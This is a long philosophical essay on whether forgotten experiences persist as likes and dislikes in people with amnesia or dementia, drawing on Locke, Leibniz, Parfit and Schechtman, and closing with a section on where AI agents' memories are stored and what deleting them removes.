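A virus might damage a man's sense of smell and make coffee taste foul, regardless of what he was drinking when he fell ill. Another man might eat prawns, fall ill that night, and find prawns disgusting from then on. If he had eaten lamb instead, he might have gone off lamb. His disgust depends on what he experienced, and in that sense it preserves some information about that evening, even if he forgets the meal.

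This kind of dependence isn't enough to make something a memory. A sunburn may show exactly where someone's straps were, but she would have burned the same way in her sleep. The film patients' moods also depended on what they had experienced, since sad films made them sad and happy ones made them happy. Unlike these moods, Boswell's preferences could lie dormant until a photograph brought them out. His preferences were therefore more like memories than the moods were, though they still weren't memories of any particular meeting.

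As with a running value, different histories can leave the same aversion. A woman who avoids her neighbour may do so because he shouted at her or because he cheated her friend, even if she has forgotten which. But ordinary memories can become vague in this way too. In an example that Michaelian and Robins take from Sven Bernecker, someone remembers receiving a new bicycle and later remembers only receiving a gift. He still remembers the event, even though his later memory would fit almost any gift.

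So a memory can be as vague as the aversion. The difference is that the man with the bicycle has a belief about the past, which would be false if nobody had given him anything. The woman's aversion doesn't include a belief about what happened. If her neighbour turns out to be kind and honest, she has misjudged him but hasn't misremembered anything.

One compromise is to say that a disposition carries the effect of an experience but not its content. This works better if it means only that the disposition has no content about the episode. Rowlands says that Rilkean memories have no content at all, which fits an odd gait or a sadness about nothing. It doesn't fit Boswell's preferences, which were about particular people and could have been mistaken about them. On the narrower reading, his preferences were memories in the psychologists' sense, but not memories of the meetings that produced them.

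The boundary may still not be sharp. If Sutton is right about traces, experience changes the connections in a brain network rather than leaving a separate record, and the content of even an ordinary memory appears only when the person remembers. The changes behind an aversion might then differ from those behind a memory mainly in what the person can do with them. When asked the right question, Claparède's patient could give details of a newspaper article she did not remember hearing. Someone could lose such details one at a time until only a like or dislike remained, and there might be no exact point at which they stopped having a memory of the event.

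## Does it keep the forgotten experience part of the person?

Boswell's dislike of the cold woman may have kept his meetings with her part of him, even though it was not a memory of them. People can mean very different things when they call an experience "part of who I am".

People who say that a forgotten experience is still part of a person may mean only that it helped to make the person who they are. If a dog bit a woman when she was two and she has been afraid of dogs ever since, this formative claim is true whether or not she remembers the bite. A biographical claim is that the experience belongs to the history of her life, which is true of everything she has ever experienced, including things that had no effect on her. The much stronger identity claim is that the experience contributes to her being the same person over time, so that the bitten child and the grown woman are one person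 partly because of the link between the bite and the fear.

The formative claim can be true when the other two are false. Suppose the dog bit the woman's mother before the woman was born, and the mother raised her to fear dogs. The bite helped shape the woman, but it isn't an event in her life, and it doesn't make her the same person as her mother.

### The argument

The case for saying that amnesic patients keep their forgotten experiences has three premises:

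1. An experience remains part of a person if it is psychologically connected with her later states.
2. A disposition that the experience caused in the right way is such a connection.
3. Patients with amnesia have dispositions of this kind.

So the forgotten experiences remain part of the patients. A psychological connection here is a direct causal link between one mental state and a later one. The conclusion follows if "part of a person" means the same thing throughout the argument. The phrase also has to mean more than the formative claim, or the argument only proves what everyone already accepts.

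Premise 3 is the best supported, by Johnson's patients as well as by Boswell. But the premise is about the effect of a single experience, and Boswell's evaluations came from several meetings. Under the updating rule, each later meeting weakens the effect of the first. A preference may therefore connect a patient strongly to a week of kindness but only barely to its first morning.

### Locke: only what the person can be conscious of

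Premise 1 conflicts with the most famous account of personal identity, in John Locke's *An essay concerning human understanding*. Locke held that a person is a thinking being that can consider itself as the same being at different times, and that consciousness allows it to do so. In his view, a man is the same person as whoever did a past action only if he can recall that action with the same consciousness he had of it at the time.

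Locke himself raised the obvious objection that someone who has irretrievably lost all memory of part of his life is surely still the one who lived it. He answered that this is the same man, meaning the same living human animal, but not the same person. What he did in that period belongs to him no more than if some other being had done it. Locke compared this to losing a hand, which is part of a man's self while he feels heat and cold in it but, once cut off, is no more part of him than any other matter.

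A surviving aversion would not change Locke's answer. He imagines a man whose soul once belonged to Nestor, a Greek hero at Troy, and says the man is not Nestor unless he is conscious of something Nestor did. Keeping Nestor's dislikes would presumably not make him Nestor either.

The same test excludes bare dispositions and also thoughts that a person doesn't recognize as memories. Claparède's patient thought of a pin but lacked "me-ness", the sense that the thought came from her own past. That sense is very close to what Locke thought made a past experience one's own.

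Locke's view has an awkward consequence for ordinary people, because nearly everyone has forgotten the first two or three years of life. If those memories are gone for good, then on his view the bitten child and the woman who fears dogs are the same human being but not the same person. His answer might be different if something could bring the memories back, since he was writing about memories that nobody could ever retrieve.

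A more serious problem is that the test can give contradictory results. H.M. could remember his childhood both at breakfast and in the evening, but by evening he could not remember breakfast. By Locke's test, the man at breakfast and the man in the evening were each the same person as the boy, but not the same person as each other. That is impossible, because if both were the same person as the boy, they must be the same person as each other. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid made this objection in 1785 with the example of an imaginary general who remembers his first campaign but has forgotten a childhood flogging that he still remembered during that campaign.

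Some patients describe something like the break Locke's test implies. One patient in *Subjective experience of ‘Stream of Consciousness Impairment’ in three patients* felt like "re-existing today" and had not heard from themselves "in forever". But these feelings seemed to come only in brief moments. And someone who complains of not having heard from themselves for a long time still assumes they existed before today.

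### Leibniz: traces that nobody notices

The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz is much more favourable to the argument in *New Essays on Human Understanding*, his long reply to Locke, written in 1703–5. He claims that the mind is full of perceptions too small or too constant to notice. Someone who lives beside a mill stops noticing the sound, though it still affects him. A person on a beach who hears the roar of the sea must also be hearing each wave a little, because a hundred thousand nothings could not add up to something.

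According to Leibniz, these unnoticed perceptions preserve traces of a person's earlier states and connect them with his present one. They make him the same individual throughout, even if he does not consciously remember the earlier states. In the 1896 translation, *New Essays Concerning Human Understanding*, Leibniz adds that memory is "not necessary nor even always possible", because so many past impressions contribute to each present thought.

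Leibniz would therefore accept that the meetings with the cold woman left something in Boswell that helped make him the same individual. But he thought every soul preserves all its past impressions. The forgotten cup of tea left a trace too, so on his view a detectable aversion is special only in letting other people see that one of the traces is there.

Leibniz also thought that a mind greater than ours could read a person's past from these traces. A running value doesn't make this possible, because different histories can leave exactly the same dislike. He could reply that those histories must also have left other differences in the person. Whether they always do is a question about brains, and nothing in the studies of amnesia suggests that a complete record survives.

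Leibniz's claim doesn't directly contradict Locke's either. The traces make someone the same individual, and animals have them too. Leibniz says that human beings must also have some special way of preserving their personhood, but he doesn't explain it in this passage. A follower of Locke could accept that all the traces exist and reply that they show only that Boswell was the same man.

### Parfit: how much one aversion adds

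The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the most useful version of premise 1. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he describes several kinds of direct psychological connection, including those between an experience and a later memory of it, and between an intention and the act that carries it out. A person is also connected to her earlier self when she keeps the same belief, desire or other psychological feature. Lasting tastes and character traits therefore count as connections, whether or not she remembers how she got them.

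Parfit says that people are connected when such connections hold, and that this connectedness comes in degrees. It is strong if at least half as many connections hold over a day as hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people. Overlapping chains of strong connectedness make up what he calls continuity. This avoids the contradiction about H.M., because he did not need to remember breakfast in the evening. Each stretch of the day only had to be strongly connected with the next.

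Suppose that 1,000 connections hold over an ordinary day, so strong connectedness requires 500. The number is invented, since nobody knows how to count beliefs and desires. A patient with severe amnesia still has most of his old beliefs, his language, his tastes and perhaps his childhood memories, so he might have 800. A new aversion would bring him to 801, but he was already well above the threshold. The aversion would determine whether someone met the threshold only if that person had exactly 499 other connections.

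This count may underweight the aversion. Parfit suggests giving more weight to connections that differ from one person to another, and a dislike of one particular neuropsychologist is far rarer than the ability to speak English. But even if his aversion to her photograph counted as ten ordinary connections, Boswell's total would rise only from 801 to 810.

The aversion looks much more important when we ask what Boswell kept from the week of the experiment. A healthy man might keep hundreds of memories, plans and opinions from such a week. Boswell could keep no new facts, so his new likes and dislikes may have been most of what he kept, apart from any skills. His old beliefs and habits already made him the same person from one week to the next, so the new likes and dislikes added little to that. But without them, those meetings might have had no later connection with him.

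Premise 2 also goes beyond Parfit's examples, in which the earlier mental state is remembered, carried out or still present. A dislike that lasts from Wednesday to Friday connects Boswell on Friday with the man who already disliked the woman on Wednesday. Premise 2 requires the earlier step, from the boring tests to the dislike, to count as a connection too. This seems reasonable, because the tests affected him through how he experienced them, and it would be odd to count the persistence of a dislike but not its formation.

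Parfit argued that what matters is how far connectedness and continuity hold, not identity, so he would not have used any of this to defend the identity claim in its usual form. For him, a description of how many connections there were, and of what kind, would be the fullest possible answer to whether the meetings were *really* part of the later Boswell.

### A scar, an implant and a duplicate

Premise 2 depends on the phrase "in the right way". The phrase has to exclude the scar that the dog left on the woman's arm, which is easy because a scar is not a mental state. A harder case is a woman who notices the scar as an adult, works out that a dog must have bitten her, and becomes nervous around dogs. Her nervousness is a mental state and the bite did cause it, but the link is too indirect to count because it depends on the scar and not on anything she felt at the time. An old hospital record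 could have had the same effect.

Suppose a surgeon implants a fear of dogs in a woman no dog has ever bitten. Her fear might feel exactly like the bitten woman's, but it preserves no earlier experience. So neither woman can tell from the fear alone whether it connects her with anything in her past.

The case is harder if the surgeon copies the fear from somebody else. Parfit imagines that a surgeon copies some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain, and she then seems to remember a visit to Venice that only Paul made. Suppose Jane also acquires Paul's dislike of pigeons. His experience in Venice caused her dislike through the trace that would normally sustain such a dislike. As it stands, premise 2 would imply that Paul's experience is part of Jane.

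The simplest repair is to require that the experience was her own. But applying this requirement means already knowing which earlier experiences were hers, which the argument was supposed to help explain. Joseph Butler made a similar objection to Locke's theory in 1736. Requiring the trace to stay in the same living brain avoids the circularity and excludes Jane. But then the brain's continued life is mainly what keeps the experience part of the patient, and it would do so just as well if she had no aversion.

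Parfit accepts the result. He thinks a psychological connection can have any cause, so Jane has a few connections with Paul, though she has thousands with her own past. This is less strange than it sounds if being "part of" someone is a matter of degree.

The three claims are easiest to tell apart when we imagine a duplicate. Suppose a machine scans Boswell at the end of the week and builds an exact copy of him. The copy prefers the warm character's photograph and avoids the cold woman's. The formative claim is true of him, because Boswell's meetings with them explain these preferences. The biographical claim seems false, since the copy is an hour old and has never met anybody. As for the identity claim, both men have the same preferences from the same source, but two men cannot both be Boswell.

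So a surviving disposition cannot by itself make someone the person who had the experience. At most, it contributes a little alongside something else, such as the same living brain or the absence of a rival candidate. The argument succeeds if "part of the person" means that the experience still directly affects her mind, which is more than leaving a scar. But it doesn't show that she would be any less the same person if the effect disappeared.

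### Schechtman: making sense of one's own past

The philosopher Marya Schechtman thinks many discussions of this kind mix up two questions, which she separates in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996). The first is whether a person at one time is the same as a person at another, and the second is which traits, actions and experiences are truly a given person's. People who call a childhood illness part of them probably mean something closer to the second.

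She answers that an experience belongs to a person to the extent that it has a place in the story through which they understand their life. They never have to tell the story aloud, but they should be able to explain parts of it when asked, and it has to fit the basic facts. An influence they can't explain belongs to them to a lesser degree.

By this standard, there is little reason to count amnesic patients' forgotten experiences as part of them. Claparède's patient and the music listener who thought that their dog had died both explained their reactions without mentioning the real cause, so each person's story included the effect of the experience but not the experience itself.

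The person doesn't have to remember the experience, however. A woman whose parents tell her about the dog can use the bite to make sense of her fear, and it then becomes part of her story although she will never remember it. Boswell could not do this for long, because he would soon forget the explanation. In *Staying Alive* (2014), Schechtman gives more weight to a person's place among other people, who can treat an infant or someone with dementia as the same person even when she cannot keep track of her own life. Similarly, Boswell's carers could know which of his favourites had been kind to him.

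In *Empathic Access* (2001), Schechtman also considers feeling. She imagines a wild young woman who becomes a respectable matron. If the older woman remembers her parties perfectly but no longer has any sympathy for what she felt at them, she has lost something important. She lacks the kind of access to her earlier point of view that would still give it some influence on her now.

Boswell was almost the reverse of the matron. What he had felt about the cold character still influenced his choices, but he could not recall the occasion or how he had seen it at the time. Each had a different half of what Schechtman describes, so her account explains why both cases seem incomplete. If we only counted connections, the two would look much the same.

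### Whether amnesic patients still know what they are like

If personality depended on remembering one's life, a patient with severe amnesia would lose far more connections than the count above allows for. In *Who Are You?*, Garland and colleagues (2021) tested seven people with severe anterograde amnesia after damage to the inner temporal lobes. Over five retest periods in a year, the patients rated themselves on the Big Five Inventory, a questionnaire about broad traits such as how outgoing, anxious or conscientious someone is.

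Their ratings remained stable, although the patients were unlikely to remember their earlier answers.

But the patients' descriptions differed from their caregivers'. The differences shrank when the caregivers described what the patients were like before their injuries. Garland and colleagues conclude that a person can keep a stable sense of self without forming new declarative memories, but may need new ones to update it.

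Seven people is a small group, and the caregivers may not have remembered the old personalities accurately. Still, the result bears on Schechtman's view. A patient could become wary of doctors through years of unpleasant treatment and still describe herself as trusting. The treatment would have helped shape her personality without changing how she sees herself.

The injury may also have changed the patients directly. K.C., the man who could not imagine his own future, had been an extroverted thrill-seeker before his motorcycle accident in 1981, by his own account and that of others. *Memory as Social Glue* describes him afterwards as polite and friendly but rather reserved. His brain damage was widespread, so something other than memory loss may have caused the change. McCormick and colleagues asked close relatives of their five patients with hippocampal damage how the patients' personalities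 had changed. The relatives had known the patients for 32 years on average. They reported the largest increase in being easily overwhelmed, followed by dependency. People who can't remember appointments naturally become more dependent on others, even without any hidden learning from forgotten events.

Losing access to old memories may affect self-knowledge differently from failing to form new ones. Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom (1996), in *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient*, studied W.J., a woman who temporarily lost her episodic memory after a head injury. She judged her own traits during the amnesia and again after she recovered, and her answers were consistent. So she did not need to remember particular events to know what she was like.

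A later case suggests that an old self-image may depend on old memories more than W.J.'s brief amnesia could show. Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues (2023), in *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory*, tested S.G., who had lost memories from before his brain was deprived of oxygen. Most people remember adjectives better after judging whether the words describe themselves than after judging whether they describe someone else. S.G. showed no sign of this advantage, though two other patients with brain damage did, and he was less certain than they were about his own traits. His case and W.J.'s may not conflict, since a person can give the same answers every time and still be unsure of them.

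None of these studies tested whether patients knew about likes or dislikes they had acquired since becoming ill. Researchers could give a patient a week like Boswell's and then ask her, without showing her any photographs, whether she disliked anyone at the hospital. If she said no but still avoided one of the photographs when shown them, the dislike would be part of her character without her knowing about it.

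### How relatives see people with dementia

Relatives also judge whether a patient is still the same person, and they don't seem to rely much on the patient's memory. In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) studied families affected by Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). Frontotemporal dementia often makes people dishonest, indifferent to social rules or unable to empathise. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who Are You? Identity and Dementia*, the researchers included ALS, which mainly attacks the nerves that control movement, as a comparison because its psychological effects are much milder.

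The researchers recruited 248 people who had a relative with one of these diseases, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory*. They then used statistical models to estimate how much each kind of symptom contributed to the feeling that the patient was no longer the same person. Moral change contributed most, and memory loss had no measurable effect. Frontotemporal dementia disrupted the patients' perceived identity more than the other diseases.

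With 248 people, a simple correlation of about 0.12 would be statistically significant. The study therefore probably didn't miss a strong effect of memory loss, but it could have missed a weak one, especially since the models had to separate the effects of several symptoms that often occur together.

*Are spousal carers’ perceptions of continuity and discontinuity within the relationship influenced by the symptoms of dementia?* (2021) found something similar among people caring for a spouse with dementia. The partner's memory problems were not correlated with how far carers felt that the relationship had continued. The paper suggests that aggression may seem out of character in a way that forgetting does not. This is only indirect evidence about identity, because a marriage can feel different even if the carer still sees their partner as the same person.

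*Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics* (2022) treats the findings of Strohminger and Nichols as a challenge to theories of psychological continuity that give too little weight to differences between traits. The findings are a problem for Locke if he was trying to describe how people ordinarily judge identity, but less of one for Parfit, who counts character as well as memory and could give moral traits more weight.

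These findings give only limited support to the argument about forgotten experiences. Relatives apparently think that someone can forget a great deal and remain the same person, but this doesn't show that they think a forgotten event remains part of the patient because it left a preference behind. Boswell's dislike of one woman was hardly a moral trait. Researchers could test this by describing two patients who have both forgotten an old friend, only one of whom is still visibly happy when he comes in, and asking people in which patient the friendship survives.

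### Why these judgments do not settle what identity is

"The same person" has two meanings. A wife may say that her husband is not the same man since his illness because he has become cruel. She means that his character has changed, and she still visits him in the hospital without doubting that he is her husband. Locke and Reid were concerned with identity in the other sense, which is about whether there is one person or two, however much that person has changed.

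Experiments have had trouble separating these meanings. *The moral self and moral duties* (2020) tried to test identity more directly by asking what moral duties people would have towards someone who had changed, in some cases through an imagined brain transplant. The paper argues that similarity alone cannot explain the answers, but concedes that its design could not entirely separate similarity from identity. Asking about duties is a better test than asking whether someone seems the same, because a man who thinks a stranger has replaced his dead father should not feel that he owes the stranger a son's care. But people may also feel less obliged to someone who has become unpleasant, even when they have no doubt about who he is.

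Even a perfect survey would show only what people believe about identity, and most people could be wrong about that, as they could about what causes a disease. The comparison isn't exact, because "person" is partly a social idea, and if Schechtman's later view is right, how others treat someone helps determine whether she continues as a person. But that view gives weight to how people live with someone over many years, which a relative's answers on a questionnaire may not reflect.

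Locke relied on ordinary language in much the same way. He noted that English speakers call a madman "not himself" or "beside himself", and took this as a sign that they thought the same person was no longer there. They may only have meant that he was behaving unlike himself. A woman who says her husband is not himself today still thinks he is the same person, and expects him to be better tomorrow.

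## Forgotten reasons: justification, responsibility and care

Boswell was right to favour the warm character, who was the most likely of the three to help him. But he could not give that person's kindness as his reason. If a nurse had asked why he trusted someone he did not recognise, he could only have said that he didn't know, or made something up. Philosophers have long discussed a similar problem about beliefs.

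### Beliefs whose evidence is gone

Alvin Goldman raised the problem of forgotten evidence in 1979, Gilbert Harman took it up in a 1986 book, and Goldman gave the standard example in *Internalism Exposed* (1999). In the version retold in *Successfully remembering a belief and the problem of forgotten evidence* (Sakuragi, 2024), Sally reads in the science section of the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for her. A year later she still believes it, but she has forgotten where she learned it and has come across no other evidence for or against it. Her belief still seems justified. If it isn't, neither is much of what people think they know, because they have forgotten the evidence for that too.

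Goldman answers that memory preserves the justification. Sally acquired the belief properly and has kept it by a reliable process, so it is still justified even though she can't say why.

Other philosophers think that only what a person has in mind now, or could bring to mind, can justify a belief. In *Internalism Defended*, Feldman and Conee (2001) point to how vividly and confidently Sally seems to remember that broccoli is healthy. They add that she could easily find new evidence, since broccoli's healthiness is common knowledge. Sakuragi notes that the second point doesn't help with more obscure beliefs, so their view relies heavily on the feeling of remembering.

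Goldman argues against the idea that this feeling justifies Sally's belief by giving a second version of the story, in which she read about broccoli in the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid. She has forgotten this too, and her belief feels exactly the same. If the feeling justifies the belief in the first story, it also justifies it in the second. A belief she should never have formed would then become justified because she forgot where it came from.

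Some philosophers accept this. According to Frise's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* (2023), they argue that someone who has lost every reason to doubt a belief has no reason to give it up. Sakuragi denies that the two Sallys would be so alike. He thinks people usually keep a belief after losing its evidence only if they keep many related dispositions, and that someone who learned from a good source will tend to have better dispositions. That may often be true, but Goldman needs just one pair of people who differ only in their pasts.

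McGrath's *The justification of memory beliefs* distinguishes whether a belief has a good history from whether the person is justified in keeping it. This distinction removes much of the disagreement. In the case where Sally read the tabloid, her belief has a bad history, but nothing she knows today gives her a reason to drop it.

### Liking and distrust

An answer about beliefs may not apply to likes and dislikes. Teroni argues that even different kinds of memory judgement need different accounts of what justifies them, and Boswell's preference was not a memory judgement.

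Feldman and Conee's answer would not help him much, because he had no feeling of remembering the warm character. He might have felt drawn to the photograph, and he could have reasoned that his feelings about people were usually right. But to know that they were usually right, he would have needed to remember whether his earlier feelings had been correct.

The view that memory preserves justification suits Boswell better. Frise reports that David Annis defended such a view partly because children have many justified beliefs but may not yet be able to think of anything that would justify them. Similarly, Boswell's preference could be justified because he acquired it from the way people treated him, whether or not he could say so, but this depends on how reliable that kind of learning is. It worked in one week-long experiment with three characters who behaved consistently, but a preference can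 also come from a pleasant voice or a resemblance to an old friend.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on what someone does with the preference. A patient who chooses one of two equally qualified nurses because he likes her loses little if he is wrong. If he refuses an urgent injection because he distrusts the doctor, he could lose a great deal, so he needs a better reason than a feeling he can't explain.

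### If the bad man was slandered

Johnson's Korsakoff patients disliked a man because of a biography they could no longer recall. Suppose the man was real and the biography was slander, so he had done nothing to deserve their dislike. A patient who heard it from a doctor she had reason to trust would still have formed her dislike reasonably, unlike a patient who heard it from a known liar. If memory preserves justification, the first patient's dislike remains better justified after both have forgotten the story, but if only present evidence counts, the two are now equally justified.

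If a nurse tells one of the patients that the story was a lie, the patient has a good reason to disregard her dislike, whichever theory is right. But she can't go back over the story to see which of her impressions depended on it, and within minutes she may forget what the nurse said, though the dislike will probably remain.

This case is awkward for the view that only present evidence counts. While the patient remembers the correction, she isn't justified in distrusting the man. Once she forgets it, she has the same feeling as before and no reason to doubt it, so her distrust apparently becomes justified again. Frise quotes a slogan for the opposing view, "garbage in, garbage out", which means that forgetting can't improve what went into memory. That seems right about her dislike, but it would be unfair to criticise her for failing to use a correction she no longer remembers.

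She may not be able to correct this by getting to know him either. Turnbull and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hinson and colleagues labelled the three decks in a gambling game with emotional words. Players chose worse when the good deck had unpleasant words on it and the bad deck had pleasant ones. A slandered man also starts with a bad label, and if the patient avoids him, she will have few chances to learn that it is wrong.

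The people around her can do more. They could arrange several short, pleasant visits from him, which might change her feelings even if she forgets each one. They could also leave her a note saying the story was false. The note would have to be where she would see it when he came in, because she would not know to look for it.

### Why people invent reasons

A man asked why he dislikes his neighbour usually can't observe what caused the dislike. He has to infer it from what he remembers, what he can see and what he thinks generally makes people dislike each other, so he can give a plausible answer even if he has forgotten the real cause. He needn't be lying, because inferring a reason can feel the same as remembering one.

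Healthy people do this even about choices they made seconds earlier. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published the best-known demonstration in 2005. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the participant had picked it. For three of the pairs, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

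People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time, they explained a choice they hadn't made. One participant mentioned liking earrings, although the woman in the photograph they had chosen wasn't wearing any. People explained choices they hadn't made about as confidently, and in about as much detail, as their real ones, so a listener can't pick out an invented reason by how it sounds.

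The experiment does not show that people invent all their reasons. The faces belonged to strangers, so many preferences may have been weak. Someone who mentioned earrings may also have correctly described what they liked about the photograph in their hand, and been wrong only in thinking they had chosen it for that reason.

An explanation can be wrong even when the preference it explains is sound. If Boswell had said he trusted the warm character because of an honest face, he would have been wrong about the cause but still right about whom to ask for help. People are usually more accurate about whether they like something than about why, though not always. Turnbull and colleagues report that healthy players in the Iowa Gambling Task sometimes rate the decks one way and choose another.

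Invented explanations are more dangerous when they accuse somebody. A woman with dementia who has come to dislike a carer may say that he steals from her. She may have made up the theft to explain a dislike that came from his rough manner, or from nothing he did. But she may be right, like Claparède's patient, who guessed that there might be a pin. Her relatives should check whether anything is missing and how he treats her, because they can't settle either question by asking her to explain again.

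### Whether people must answer for such attitudes

The philosopher Angela Smith thinks that people can be responsible for attitudes they never chose. In her thesis, *Attitudes, Agency, and Responsibility*, she argues that an attitude is a person's own, in the sense that matters for responsibility, if it depends on their judgements about what counts as a reason. Others can then fairly ask the person to defend it. Hubbs explains that answering for an attitude means giving reasons that are at least meant to justify it.

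Smith's main example in a 2005 article is forgetting a friend's birthday. She had not chosen to forget it, but both she and her friend felt she owed an apology. Smith thinks this makes sense because what people forget can reveal how much they care.

Neil Levy (2005) disagrees, arguing in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* that an attitude can be bad without its owner being to blame for it. He thinks blame requires control, and control requires knowing what one is doing. If plants turned out to suffer when picked, people who had picked roses would have caused harm, but nobody should blame them for it. He says Smith owed her friend a real apology only if she could reasonably have done something to make herself more likely to remember. Otherwise her apology served to reassure the friend, like saying sorry after losing one's balance on a crowded train and stepping on someone's foot.

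Suppose a healthy woman on a hiring committee gives a low mark to an applicant who was rude to her at a party ten years ago. She has forgotten the party but still dislikes him. On Smith's view, her colleagues can ask her to justify the dislike, and if she can't, she should admit that it is unfair. Levy would not blame her for the dislike, or for the mark if she had no way of knowing what influenced it. But once a colleague points out that nothing in the application explains the mark, she can change it, and she is responsible if she doesn't.

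They would therefore want much the same thing to happen at the meeting, but they disagree about whether she was at fault before anyone spoke. Levy argues that asking her to justify her attitude doesn't settle this, because the request is about what she should do next.

His view is also less lenient than it may appear, because it allows for indirect control. He accepts that a doctor who took the job knowing she lacked the necessary skill is responsible for harming her patients, even if she could not have treated them better. A woman who knows that she often takes unexplained dislikes to people could ask for applications without names or photographs. If she doesn't, Levy could blame her for the unfair mark after all.

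Boswell had no such options. If someone had persuaded him that the cold woman was only playing a part, he would soon have forgotten it. Smith's view requires only that an attitude be the kind of thing that reasons can in principle change. Levy compares Boswell to the driver of a car whose steering wheel has fallen off, who has no control even though drivers can normally steer cars.

Smith could reply that she doesn't think control matters, and that Boswell's dislike was still his own evaluation of the woman. This is true, but it doesn't explain what blaming him for the dislike would add to saying that it was unfair. David Shoemaker avoids the problem by separating three kinds of responsibility. On his view, an attitude can belong to a person who isn't answerable for it. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012), Smith argues against him that there is only one kind. Boswell's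 case favours Shoemaker, because people could learn something about Boswell from the dislike even though he was in no position to defend or correct it.

A conditioned response is a simpler case. If a patient still sweats at the sight of a blue slide when she knows that no noise will follow, the sweating doesn't depend on her judgement, so neither Smith nor Levy would ask her to answer for it.

### Duties to people who will forget

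Unlike the patient, a carer can remember how she has treated him and act differently. Her treatment of him still matters even if he will soon forget it, because people can enjoy an afternoon without being able to recall it later. *Happiness, positive emotions, and subjective well-being in dementia* rejects the suggestion that people can't be called happy if they are unable to form an overall judgement of their lives. It cites evidence that people with moderate and even severe dementia still experience happiness.

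*Preserved Consciousness in Alzheimer's Disease and Other Dementias* reports that patients tend to take on the emotions of people around them, so an irritable carer may upset a patient without saying anything unkind. It also cites evidence that even in the later stages, patients can still reliably report their emotions, even if they can't recall what caused them. A daughter who wants to know how her father is may therefore learn more by asking how he feels than what he did that morning.

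The film and music experiments followed people's moods for about half an hour, and few studies have tested whether people with dementia form new preferences. The evidence therefore doesn't support the idea that every forgotten visit does lasting good.

It also does not show that emotion is always intact. In *Emotion Processing for Arousal and Neutral Content in Alzheimer's Disease*, Satler, Uribe and colleagues (2010) showed a neutral story and an emotional one to 14 patients and 10 healthy people. The healthy people rated the two stories differently, but the patients did not. The studies listed in *Preserved and Impaired Emotional Memory in Alzheimer’s Disease* include one in which patients sorted scenes by emotion as well as healthy people did, and another in which patients did worse with stories.

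Carers can't safely assume that a patient will forget. The two bereaved patients described in *Emotional Memory in Patients with Alzheimer's Disease* remembered a relative's death over a long period, even as their disease progressed.

Even when a patient does forget, the pain was real while it lasted. Suppose you need an operation tomorrow and can take a drug that will erase all memory of it. You might well want the drug, but you would still want an anaesthetic. Forgetting can greatly reduce the total harm by sparing someone bad memories and the dread of a second operation, but it doesn't reduce the pain felt during the first.

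Forgetting can also make a harm worse. If a carer washes a woman roughly for ten minutes every morning, the woman suffers for about 61 hours a year. If she remembered, she could complain to her son or ask for a different carer. But she forgets, so she will tell her son that nothing is wrong, and if she begins to resist washing, the staff may decide that she is difficult. Because she can't report what happens to her, other people have a greater duty to check.

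A harder case is a widow with dementia who asks every morning where her husband is. If the staff tell her he is dead, she may grieve each time as if hearing it for the first time, and her sadness may outlast her memory of the conversation. The research on moods is therefore a reason not to repeat the news bluntly on the assumption that she will soon forget. It doesn't show that the staff should lie to her, because she may want the truth even when it hurts. They could first ask about him to find out whether she wants to know where he is or just misses him.

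## AI agents whose behaviour outlasts deleted memories

An AI agent can also keep treating someone badly after losing the record of the reason. An agent here is a language model (a program that generates text) connected to tools that let it carry out tasks such as ordering goods. Suppose a company uses one to buy parts. In March the agent pays a supplier for 500 bearings, and only 300 arrive. The company later deletes the record of the order. In June a manager asks the agent to rank five suppliers, and it puts that supplier last without mentioning the bearings.

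This resembles Boswell's avoidance of the cold woman but may have a much simpler explanation. Information from an agent's past can be stored in only a few places, and whoever runs the agent can often inspect or replace them.

### Where an agent's past can lie

The most obvious place is the current conversation. A language model doesn't keep anything by itself from one answer to the next. For each answer, the software around it sends it a text called the context, which contains the latest request and usually the earlier messages.

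The context has a maximum length, which months of work will exceed. Many agents therefore also have a memory store, which is text or data the software keeps outside the model. When a new request arrives, the software searches the store and copies whatever seems relevant into the context.

The model may have written much of the store itself. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The software gives the model some new messages and related memories from the store, and the model writes new memories, such as single facts, updates of older facts or summaries of a session. In one test, 2,795 turns of conversation produced 967 memories. Because the model's input includes old memories when it writes new ones, a detail can pass from a message into a memory, and from that memory into a summary.

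The last place is the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to any context. Ohrimenko (2026) points out in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* that a conversation does not change them. The weights change only when a developer trains the model further, but the training data may include past conversations.

Only a preference stored in the agent's weights is much like Boswell's. A surviving note such as "avoid this supplier" is more like a diary that an amnesic patient reads every morning. Anyone can read the note, and it affects the agent only when it is in the agent's context.

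### What deletion removes

Developers let users delete chats and memories, but usually as separate steps. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not delete a saved memory that came from it, and deleting the saved memory leaves any mention of the same fact in past chats. To get rid of a fact, a user has to delete the saved memory and the chats that mention it, and remove it from any files or connected apps that contain it. The "Don't mention this again" option only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the fact up.

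Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes two versions of Claude's memory. In the older version, which some business customers still have, deleting a conversation also removes it from Claude's summary of past chats. In the newer version, memories taken from a deleted conversation remain until the user deletes them too.

Some copies of a memory remain even after a thorough deletion. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Anthropic tells agent developers that deleting a memory does not erase its version history, which stays available for a set period unless the developer deletes the whole store. *Forget the Lineage* found that mem0, a widely used memory tool, writes the old text of a deleted memory into a history table. These copies matter for privacy, but they can't have caused the supplier's low ranking unless something put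 them back into the agent's context.

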